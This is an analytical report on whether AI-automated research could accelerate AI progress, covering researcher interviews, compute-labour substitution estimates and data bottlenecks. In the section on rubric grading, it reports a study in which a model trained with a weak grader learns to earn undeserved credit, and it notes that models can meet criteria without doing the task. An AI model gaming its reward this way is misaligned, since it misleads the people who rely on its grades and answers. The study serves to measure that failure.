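The researchers had to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company. Each copy had the abilities of the person it replaced and thought 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times the labour. The copies ran on additional chips, so they used none of the compute for experiments, and the company's other compute kept growing at its recent rate. Both conditions are more favourable to research than a fixed stock of compute would be.

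Each researcher first estimated how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone. The interviewer then asked how long the company would need to make the progress that would otherwise take three, ten or thirty years, although some researchers answered for other periods.

| Researcher | Speedup of a past project | Overall progress | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 years' worth in 2; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 |
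| 2 | 2 to 10 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 60 years' worth in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 years' worth in 0.3; 10 in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 10 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 years' worth in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 |

Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20 times and notes that the researchers felt very unsure of their numbers.

Most of them said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more ideas would only lengthen the queue. Another could list many things worth improving, from model structure to training data, but said that each would still need compute to test. There was also some doubt about whether so many workers could be useful at once. They might struggle to divide up the work, or spend their time reviewing one another's code.

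They disagreed about what would happen later. One expected the company to use up the easy advances, after which better algorithms would bring less and less without more compute. Another thought the field would probably see a change as large as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, within three to ten years. Looking for such a change takes a lot of exploratory thinking, which the company would have in abundance.

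No one estimated a multiplier above 20, even with 900 times the labour. Greenblatt's formula, with the compute for experiments unchanged, would give about 42. But these estimates are guesses by five people whom the interviewer found through professional contacts, made when AI could do little of the work they were asked to imagine. Forethought thinks the interviewees best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress, so a broader sample might well have given lower estimates. The scenario also left out AI systems that are better researchers than the staff, and AI 2027 gets its multipliers of 250 and 2,000 from such systems. The interviews are a reason to doubt that speed and numbers alone could produce a factor of 1,000, but they provide little evidence about what better judgement would add.

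### Getting more out of each chip

The interviewer also asked about four ways to get more from the same chips. The researchers' answers, mostly about how much faster the experimental part of a project would go, differ enormously:

| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of chips and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
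| 2 | 1.5 to 2 | less than from fixing bugs | more than from fixing bugs | about the same as from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "massively" faster | not much |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 |

Multiplying the gains across a row, much as Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply similar gains in their forecast for the superhuman coder, does not reproduce the overall speedups that Researchers 3 and 5 expected. For Researcher 3, the product is between 400 and 20,000, but the overall estimate was only 20. For Researcher 5, the product is about 1.5, but the overall estimate was at least 3. Either the gains overlap, or other parts of the work matter more than these four. The figures are better evidence of how little the researchers agreed than of the gains' combined effect.

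Some of these savings are limited. Fixing bugs can save only the computing power that bugs now waste, which isn't much in large runs because teams usually find the errors in small trial runs first. One researcher saw more to gain if "bugs" include misguided experiments, which somebody runs in full before realising that they could never have answered the question. AI systems could prevent some of that waste by checking every plan in advance.

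They could also watch every run and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. The chip time saved depends on how many runs fail and how early the failure becomes clear. If half of all runs are clearly failing a tenth of the way through, stopping them there frees enough chip time for 1.8 times as many experiments. If nine in ten are failing at that point, the company can run about five times as many.

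Companies could also get more computation from the chips they already have. To estimate costs at MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu assume that most training uses 15 to 35 per cent of the chips' theoretical capacity. Perfect use would therefore give three to seven times as much computation, and somewhat more in experiments, where chips spend more time idle. One interviewee thought there was little left to gain because companies already optimise their use of chips heavily, especially in large runs.

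The company could also move chips from serving customers to research. Anthropic already uses at least 66 per cent of its compute for training, research and internal work, so turning every customer away would give it at most 1.5 times as much compute for those purposes. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, so it could have doubled its research compute.

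On a generous estimate, better use of the chips might give a factor of ten, turning customers away a factor of two and stopping early a factor of five, for a combined factor of 100. To reach 1,000, the company would need another factor of ten from somewhere else, because it can make each of these savings only once.

Choosing better experiments has no such obvious limit. One interviewee suspected that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, and that abundant labour would help the company find more of those few. AI systems could read the entire research literature and pass ideas between teams at once. Another interviewee thought that good researchers already choose well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anybody could do. They disagreed largely about research taste, and neither had measurements to support their view.

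Smaller experiments look like the most promising way to save computing power. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If researchers could always learn what they needed at a thousandth of the scale, they could run 1,000 tests with the computing power that one now uses. Small experiments are also limited more by coding time than by chips, so faster coding helps them most. But companies already test most ideas on small models first, and today's pace of progress includes that saving. Any further gain has to come from shrinking experiments that researchers still think they need to run at a larger scale.

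Each improvement in training efficiency reduces the computing power needed for the next experiment, so a fixed stock of chips can run more and more experiments. Researcher 2 thought that four kinds of change could each double the speed: using less precise arithmetic in parts of the calculation, and adjusting the models' structure, their training data and the optimiser (the procedure that corrects the model during training). If those gains multiply, the combined speedup is 16-fold. Improvements made after the main training run can be larger still. Forethought cites an analysis in which single innovations in prompting, fine-tuning or scaffolding often improved performance in a particular area as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as using about 100 times. Research of this kind usually needs few chips, so it would suit a company with far more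 labour than compute.

The benefit of more efficient training depends on how much compute a useful experiment needs. If a model as good as GPT-3 could be trained on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments on one. But they might learn little about a frontier model that had improved just as much in the meantime. If a useful experiment must always use, say, a hundredth of the compute of the final training run, then with a fixed stock of chips it needs as much compute as before, however efficient training becomes. A company would get better models from its experiments but couldn't run more experiments.

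## Can more thinking make up for missing computing power?

A company that cannot run more experiments may still learn more from each one. With enough research labour, it could choose the most informative experiments, predict some results without running the experiments, and analyse the other results more carefully. How far this can go depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ from the records of AI companies. Their two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about whether labour can make up for limited compute.

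### Estimating σ from company budgets

Suppose chips become much cheaper while salaries stay the same. A company that can easily replace labour with compute will buy so many more chips that compute takes a larger share of its budget. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions will keep roughly the same mix, so compute's share will fall. The share stays constant when σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is exactly 1.

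Whitfill and Wu assume that each company gets its research done as cheaply as it can, which gives this equation:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the average wage and r the price of a unit of computation. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute and companies respond by using 2 per cent more compute per employee, σ is 2.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. (The regressions use 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although those spans add up to only 25.) Staff numbers come from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't distinguish researchers from other employees. Financial statements give the wages at DeepMind up to 2023 and at OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled in the remaining wages from job advertisements,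 salary websites and news reports. They based the price of compute on the rental price of the chips each company was probably using at the time, adjusted for the chips' speed.

Research compute was the hardest to find. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from Epoch AI's figures for the compute used to train each company's models. A press report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and every year. The ratio is doubtful. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate by You (2025) that final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute that year. By that estimate, everything else used about nine times as much compute as those runs, though the two sources may count different things as training. If the ratio is wrong by the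 same factor throughout, the error changes only the constant and σ is unaffected. If the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates of σ could be wrong.

Using compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute is 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 when they simulate the uncertainty in their data. On this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes.

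The other version assumes that research on larger models needs larger experiments, so the input is now the number of experiments a company can run near the frontier, E = xK/T, where T is the compute it uses for training. The factor x allows for learning from smaller models: if an experiment at a thousandth of the frontier scale is informative enough, x is 1,000. The equation gains a term:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

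The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when uncertainty in the data is included. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more frontier-scale experiments.

### Why one assumption reverses the answer

Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute during these years. The price of a single calculation fell steeply, so if research needs calculations, companies were devoting more of their budgets to something that was getting cheaper. Buyers do that when they can use it in place of something more expensive, in this case researchers' labor. But training runs grew faster than chips became cheaper, so the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. If research needs such experiments, the growing share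 went to something that was getting more expensive, which happens when buyers can't easily replace it with something else.

Whitfill and Wu reran both versions with different data and methods:

| Test | σ, compute as input (standard error) | σ, frontier experiments as input (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
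| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is generous to the compute version. A different way of calculating chip prices lowers σ to 0.89, and a value below 1 implies a ceiling. The data since 2020 also can't distinguish σ from 1.

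Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. The compute version has better data, but if it described research correctly, adding training compute to the equation should have left σ unchanged. The obvious reason it didn't is that companies bought more chips partly because they had discovered that larger models work better, while the compute version attributes all the growth in purchases to falling prices.

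The experiments version has a separate problem because the number of frontier experiments, which it is supposed to be about, never varies in the data. Research compute is always a third of training compute, so the same series appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out. The regression then tests only whether a company with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when wages rose relative to chip prices. Employment did not fall in this way, so the estimate of σ is near zero, but companies that were hiring as fast as they could had many reasons unrelated to wages.

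The next table applies the CES formula to a range of these estimates, using today's stock of chips and equal weights on labour and compute. Two rows use the ends of 95 per cent intervals based on the larger standard errors.

| σ | Where it comes from | Research from 1,000 times the labour | Labour needed for 1,000 times the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Compute version | 330 | about 3,100 times |
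| 1.30 | Its lower end | 110 | about 13,000 times |
| 0.89 | Compute version, other chip prices | 16 | impossible |
| 0.72 | Upper end of the experiments version | 5 | impossible |
| 0 | Experiments version | 1 | impossible |

A thousandfold speedup is possible in the top two rows, where a company needs only several thousand times today's research labour. It is impossible in the other three. But every row extrapolates from a period when the opposite change was happening. During the decade covered by the data, compute grew much faster than staff, so the number of researchers per chip fell. Automated research would raise that number thousands of times, and σ may not be the same under those conditions.

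The experiments version treats x as fixed, which assumes that AI researchers are no better than people at learning from small experiments. If they were 1,000 times better, progress could speed up 1,000-fold even if σ were zero and no substitution were possible. The dispute then depends on how much AI researchers can learn from small experiments.

### Improvements that only large models show

Some changes to an AI model help equally at every size, while others help more as the model grows, so small tests understate or miss their benefits. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out how much past progress came from each kind.

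They started from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They then took a small modern model, removed improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same score. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch to today's basic network design, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. With estimates from the literature for better data and other untested changes, the total was still a factor of less than 100.

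Most of the missing efficiency seems to come from two changes whose value grows with scale. One is the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target score, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, which takes a larger run. Extrapolating this trend to the largest training budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

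The other change was a correction to a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues published the original rule in 2020. It gave too little compute to text, partly because it was based on small models. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it two years later with a model called Chinchilla. The two rules are about equally efficient within the range that Kaplan's team tested, but the corrected one is 3.7 times as efficient at the training budgets of 2023. The original experiments were careful, and thinking more about them might not have revealed that the rule would fail at larger scale.

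Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold total gain by 2023. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale, where successive gains add up. That share depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer they trained for this comparison had 29 million parameters. But the two changes still account for most of the gain when the researchers vary the measured difference in scaling by a quarter either way. The experiments didn't test better training data, and the study stops in 2023, before the main advances in reasoning models.

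This is a problem for a company that hopes to replace large experiments with small ones and more thinking. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limited compute could hinder the discovery of new algorithms as well as their use, and that some methods might look worse than existing ones until someone tries them at scale.

Their own work suggests that the problem is only partial, though. They detected the transformer's growing advantage with models that anyone could train, by comparing several sizes and looking at the slope. An AI company with abundant labour could do this for every promising idea. It would still need some large runs to check the extrapolations, because the slope can change, as Kaplan's team found. If a year's worth of progress ordinarily took 1,000 large checks, a 1,000-fold speedup with the same chips would leave time for only one check per year's worth of progress.

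A fixed stock of computing power also affects the baseline for software progress. Part of what researchers measure as software progress comes from using an old improvement in ever larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers of one modern type, trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't rise relative to ordinary transformers, because the newer type has the same twofold advantage over those at every size. Once training runs stop growing, this source of apparent progress ends, and new ideas have to replace it. A discovery as good as the transformer would still bring its whole benefit at the current scale straight away, but that benefit would not keep growing.

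### Davidson's case against a hard ceiling

Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks (April 2025, revised May 2025) that a hard ceiling is far from certain. He was replying to Epoch AI researchers who had cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Applied to AI research, that estimate would cap the speedup at about 6 times. Davidson had heard that estimates from across the economy put ρ, a related measure of substitutability, between −1.2 and −0.15, which gives caps from about 2 to about 100 times.

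Davidson doubts that such figures say much about AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also describe the effect of adding workers, and nobody has data on what happens to a factory when its workers think 100 times faster or become much more intelligent than any human. Davidson expects compute to limit those gains less than the gains from extra workers. His point about range is sound, but if the estimates are useless that far out, they can neither establish nor rule out a low ceiling.

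In principle, he adds, thought can replace computing power entirely. A company with unlimited researchers could have them work through a neural network's calculations in their heads and never run an experiment. He offers this only as a toy example of why computing power can't set a strict ceiling if the number of researchers is unlimited. The substitution doesn't work for AI researchers, because they run on chips themselves. An AI system that simulates a network by reasoning about each multiplication uses far more computing power than the network would.

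Davidson also argues, more importantly in practice, that better algorithms let a fixed stock of chips run more experiments. That gain disappears if only near-frontier experiments count, but Davidson replies that, by this reasoning, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the past decade, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet progress has not slowed. One commenter objected that the number may not have fallen at individual companies. A company that spends 100 times as much on each model can also spend 100 times as much on experiments, and so run as many as before at 0.1% of frontier scale. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that the number stayed constant because no data series was available. Without a count of these experiments at each company, the historical record is consistent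 with either side.

Apart from the existence of several routes to better AI, the argument Davidson trusts most is that a low ceiling on the pace of AI research is hard to believe. He thought through what a company with trillions of superintelligent researchers could do and asked people in the field. He finds a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. He concludes from this that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Because this range comes from his judgement about the ceiling, it can't serve as independent evidence about the ceiling.

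Nor does it help much with a factor of 1,000. With equal weights, any ρ below about −0.1 rules that factor out, which disposes of half of his range. In the other half the labour requirements are enormous:

| ρ | Labour needed for 1,000 times the research |
|---|---|
| −0.08 | about 18 billion times today's |
| −0.05 | about 42 million times |
| −0.01 | about 1.7 million times |
| 0 | 1 million times |

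Equal weights may also overstate labour's contribution. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, put compute's weight at about two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending. With that weight, even without a ceiling, 1,000 times the labour yields about 10 times the research, and 1,000 times the research takes a billion times the labour.

Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements will raise effective training compute by a factor of at least 100,000 within a year on fixed hardware, despite compute bottlenecks. At today's rate of one doubling every six months, that gain would take a little over eight years, so the average multiplier in that year would be about eight, far below 1,000. He also expects compute to matter little at first and much more after labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. A company would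 need to be well into that later stage to reach a multiplier of 1,000.

### If ρ were low, would compute budgets have shrunk?

One commenter on the note pointed out that the CES formula treats compute and labour symmetrically, so if a shortage of compute limits what labour can do, a shortage of labour must also limit what compute can do. By the commenter's estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude over 13 years, while labour grew by only three or four. With a low ρ, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago, and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper. At ρ = −0.4, a hundredfold fall in the relative price of compute should cut spending on compute, relative to wages, to about a quarter of its old level, but spending on compute rose.

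Davidson found this compelling against the simple formula and took it as another reason to think ρ is above −0.2. He thought it was weaker if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, because companies have to spend more and more on compute just to keep that number steady. Whitfill and Wu's estimates come from the same facts and the same two readings of them, so the budgets shouldn't count as separate evidence against a ceiling.

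The commenter also suggested an asymmetric form of the sceptical view, in which extra compute always helps but extra labour multiplies progress only up to some limit, however many chips there are. A company with too few researchers for its chips could run larger experiments, which need no more staff. But if it had too few chips for its researchers, they would eventually have planned every experiment as well as anyone could and would have nothing left to do.

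This fits the growth in compute budgets, and it doesn't require ρ to be low everywhere. It also implies that if labour and compute grow together for long enough, further labour becomes worthless, which the commenter found hard to accept. Davidson thought this might be true at some point, though probably not before a tenfold speedup.

The model doesn't specify the limit, which could be 10 times today's rate of progress or 10,000 times. We can't estimate it from past budgets, because no company has ever had far more research labour than its chips could use. The commenter thought a limit as low as 10 unlikely, because it would be a strange coincidence if the returns to better and faster researchers ran out just above the level of the people now employed. This is a fair argument against 10 but a much weaker one against 100 or 300, and either of those limits would prevent a thousandfold speedup.

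### Thinking longer between experiments

Researchers can now use AI systems to observe the trade-off on a small scale. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. Each participant decides which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent, the same for everyone, writes the code and runs them. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. If a model needs half as much chip time as the best expert to reach the same score, its compute multiplier is 2.

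The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. So better choices can save compute, at least on problems of this size.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the effect of more thinking by the same model. While an experiment was running, they did not let the older Opus 5.0 idle until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) or the experiment had finished. The model began to write down numerical predictions, set conditions for stopping a run early, and search the literature more widely. It became 1.38 times as compute-efficient, but the interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The total cost per run rose by 53 per cent. From the prices they give, very roughly $140 of extra spending saved less than $30 of chip time. The extra thinking was therefore poor value for experiments on one chip, but it could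 be excellent value for an experiment on 10,000 chips, if planning it takes no more thought.

A researcher who could predict an experiment's result wouldn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results in the same attempt. The same experiment gives slightly different scores each time, so even the best possible predictions would have some error. The models have closed about half of the gap between the error from repeating the last score and this minimum error. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90 per cent of it by October 2030. The saving in compute would probably be smaller than this suggests, because a good researcher has least reason to run the experiments whose results are easiest to predict.

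The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate it would pass 1,000 in a little over two years. An attempt with a multiplier of 1,000 would have to match the expert's best result in 2.4 minutes of chip time instead of 40 hours. But scoring a single submission can take several minutes, and any chip time it uses counts towards the total. Long before that point, the multiplier would depend on how short a useful training run can be, however good the researcher. The quality of the models' final results relative to the expert's has doubled only about every 15 months, so it is evidently easier to reach a known standard with less compute than to go far beyond it with the same amount.

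### An experiment that would measure σ

TasteVal varied how much a model thought while keeping the limit on chip time fixed. This gives the rate at which thinking replaces chip time, but only at one point. To estimate σ, researchers would have to measure how quickly that rate worsens as thinking becomes more plentiful and chip time scarcer.

The direct test is to give similar research teams the same problem and randomly vary their labour and compute, independently of each other. If ten times the labour doubles the progress of teams with plenty of chips but does nothing for teams with few, labour and compute are strong complements in that kind of research. If it also doubles the progress of teams with few chips, σ is close to 1. If it more than doubles their progress, σ is higher.

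Ho and Whitfill propose randomising researchers' compute budgets and testing how reliably algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The second test matters because a trial with small models could find that thinking easily substitutes for compute, even if this isn't true at the frontier. They concede that checking this at full scale takes a frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford.

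Whitfill and Wu planned randomised trials of their own. A year later, both contributed to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, who write that the way labour, AI capabilities and experiment compute combine is still poorly understood. They ask companies to publish their spending on experiments over time, and note that there are no public data on how much inference compute goes into research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a growth model from October, leaves a full account of compute's roles to future work. METR (2026) has begun to compare people and AI agents at making a small language model train faster, but it compares them by the total cost of labour, tokens and chips, which doesn't show how far one of these inputs can replace another.

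A proper trial would be much easier to run with AI researchers than with people. Nobody can hire 1,000 times as many scientists for half of the teams in a study, but an AI company can give some of its agents 1,000 times as many tokens to think with. The company could then test how well thinking substitutes for computing power over the range that matters here, at least on small models, instead of extrapolating from a decade in which labour was always the scarcer input.

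## Does progress depend on data that only people and the world can supply?

An AI company with unlimited research labour and chips would still need data to train its models, and most of that data originally came from people. In pre-training, the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a large collection of human writing. Later it learns from demonstrations of good work and through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks and gets a reward for each success. Even if research ran a thousand times faster, people would still write, demonstrate and grade at their usual speed.

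### Quantity, quality and coverage

Tom Davidson distinguishes three kinds of data shortage in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). (He credits the breakdown to Herbie Bradley, whose own views are closer to the sceptics'.)

A company short of quantity needs more of the kind of data it already has, such as more articles like those on Wikipedia or more coding exercises of the same difficulty. A company short of quality has examples of the right skill but needs better ones. It might have many mediocre solutions to hard mathematics problems and want an expert's solution with every step explained. If the shortage is of coverage, the data doesn't show the skill at all. The data may include thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of anybody building one, and it may include nothing on how to operate a machine in a factory.

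AI systems can relieve the first shortage fairly easily by writing variations on the data they already have. That doesn't help much with the third, because variations on a finished spreadsheet don't show how somebody made it.

### Synthetic data that a computer can check

To make synthetic data for mathematics or programming, a model writes problems and attempts to solve them. A computer discards the failed attempts, and the rest become training data. This works because checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learns in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify a proof.

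Programs are also easy to check, since a computer can run them. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), AI agents put bugs into real software and then learn to repair them, with no bug reports or tests from people. *SWE-growth* (2026) started from 101 software problems and let a model practise on new repair tasks generated from them. When the model failed every attempt at a task, a teacher model supplied a repair that had passed the tests. The student model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, rose from 27.7 to 31.7 per cent after two rounds. This modest gain required very little new material from people.

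Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested how much of the benefit comes from checking. They had one model act both as a proposer, which wrote a short Python program and an input, and as a solver, which predicted what the program would print. A filter ran each program twice and accepted the task only if the program worked and printed the same thing both times. Before training, the model predicted about 14 per cent of outputs correctly. Training raised this to between 67 and 71 per cent with the filter on, but lowered it to below 1 per cent with the filter off.

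The quality of the filter mattered more than the quality of the reward. With the filter on, a solver rewarded for agreeing with its own other attempts, right or wrong, still reached 67 per cent. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time, and even a reward for matching the true output failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output changed from run to run.

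The method has limits even when checking is perfect. A checker can confirm that an answer is right, but not that the problem was worth practising. Pu and colleagues found that learning levelled off in the stable runs because the proposer could invent only so many new kinds of problem. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) notes that gains from several methods in which a model generates its own training signal stall or reverse after many rounds.

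### When nobody can check the answer exactly

Companies can't test medical advice by running it, as they can a program, so they often grade such answers with a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Another AI model checks which items an answer satisfies.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on about 12,500 medical questions and 19,800 science questions. A panel of three much stronger models then rechecked the grading. For the checklist items on which the small model had just started to earn credit, the researchers counted how often all three models judged the credit undeserved.

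| Grader used in training | Undeserved new credit, medicine | Undeserved new credit, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the small model got better and better at earning undeserved credit. Later in training, it lost a quarter of its improvement on a separate medical benchmark, while the model with the strong grader kept improving.

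The rubrics were still flawed even with a better grader. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and wordier. The judges in all these comparisons were AI models, though the panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with one another.

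A company could ask experts to grade everything instead, but there aren't enough of them. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tests a way to train a model with a small amount of expert judgement. The task is to rewrite search queries in financial services, where only a specialist can say whether a new query is better. A simple pass-or-fail reward gave every attempt the same score in 93.5 per cent of cases, so the model had nothing to learn from in those cases. A mixture of automatic measures and criteria from experts distinguished between attempts in 44 per cent of cases, and search results improved by up to about 6 per cent. The same amount of expert time can therefore cover many more answers than if experts judged each one, but somebody still has to notice when a model finds a new way to satisfy the criteria without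 doing the task.

### Can synthetic text replace human writing?

In pre-training, synthetic text is often human text that a model has rewritten, for example as a tutorial or a set of questions and answers. Experiments have compared models trained only on such text with models also trained on the originals.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on up to 200 billion tokens. Models trained only on rewritten web pages learned no faster than models trained on ordinary ones. Models trained on a mix of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster when there was a lot of data. Training only on newly written synthetic textbooks was clearly worse than training on web text.

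In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Training on the best collection of ordinary web text gave a score of 13.77.

| Web pages rewritten as | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
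| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The mixture of synthetic and web text scored highest every time, though the difference was tiny for mathematics problems, which beat web text even on their own. The web text mostly added an ordinary grasp of language and everyday situations. When Niklaus and colleagues varied the proportions, scores were highest with 60 to 80 per cent synthetic text.

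Other experiments find very different proportions. Kang and colleagues find that about 30 per cent synthetic text works best. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) finds that the best share is about 12.5 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25 per cent for one with 6 billion. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the tests. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict human writing, which favours models trained on a lot of it. The experiments also disagree about the effect of model size, since Kang and colleagues expect larger models to tolerate less synthetic text. Nobody has published such a comparison at the scale of a frontier model.

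Keeping some original text seems to matter more than the exact ratio. In *DataOrchestra* (2026), two rewriting methods did poorly on their own but recovered when half of the training text was good, unaltered web text. A third method, which left good passages unchanged, beat all of those mixtures on its own, and adding good web text improved it further.

*It's All Training* (2026) provides the strongest evidence for purely synthetic training. Its researchers turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles, plus some smaller sources, into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. A model with 600 million parameters trained on this collection scored 11 to 17 points higher than identical models trained on Wikipedia itself or on educational documents, even after those two had received extra training in answering questions. But it lagged behind other small models on tests of broad knowledge.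 When Niklaus and colleagues compared four synthetic collections, using a much shorter training run and different tests, this one came last. The collection also depended on human writing beyond its sources, because the models that generated it had learned from human writing.

None of these experiments needs *new* human writing, so a company can use the same library in every training run, however fast the runs follow one another. If mixing in human text were the only requirement, data would hardly limit the speed of research. But the library only covers what people have already written about, and fast research would soon produce things that aren't in it.

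### Davidson's case that data delays an explosion without stopping it

Davidson is least worried about the quantity of data. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate software progress, which includes getting by with less data, so they don't assume that data keeps growing. A company with a fixed stock of chips could hardly use much more data anyway, because training the same model on ten times as much data takes about ten times as much computing power. Researchers need many experiments, but they can reuse the same data in each. Davidson concedes that some improvements work best with more compute and more data, and that losing those improvements could very plausibly block an explosion. He counts this as a compute limit, because it results from the fixed stock of chips.

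Quality is a more serious problem. Much of what researchers measure as software progress may come from better data, and that data has come from people who were better at the task than the models were. Once models surpass these people, they can no longer improve by copying them. Scale AI and other suppliers have moved from casual workers to experts with credentials. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples.

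AI systems would then have to make better data than any that exists. They could think about a task for a long time, produce a better answer than usual, and train the next model to give such answers quickly. They could also set problems that they can't yet solve but whose solutions they can check, as human experts already do. Davidson expects this to work, but it takes more effort than copying an expert, and long thinking uses scarce chips.

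He then makes an argument about coverage that he calls the paradigm tax. Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of articles, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it. If AI researchers invented a replacement, the only writing about it would be a few papers by its inventors. Models need 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever reads, so they couldn't learn much from those papers. AI systems that matched human researchers on the old methods could fall behind them on the new ones. The systems could write their own tutorials and practice problems, but that takes time and computing power, and synthetic text is often less useful. The alternative is to avoid promising ideas because no model would understand them well enough.

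The need for data from people and the world would slow progress mainly early on. Davidson roughly estimates that when AI systems alone can do as much research as people alone, software progress will be only about three times faster than before. Later, he expects models to learn about as efficiently as people, so they would need only a handful of papers.

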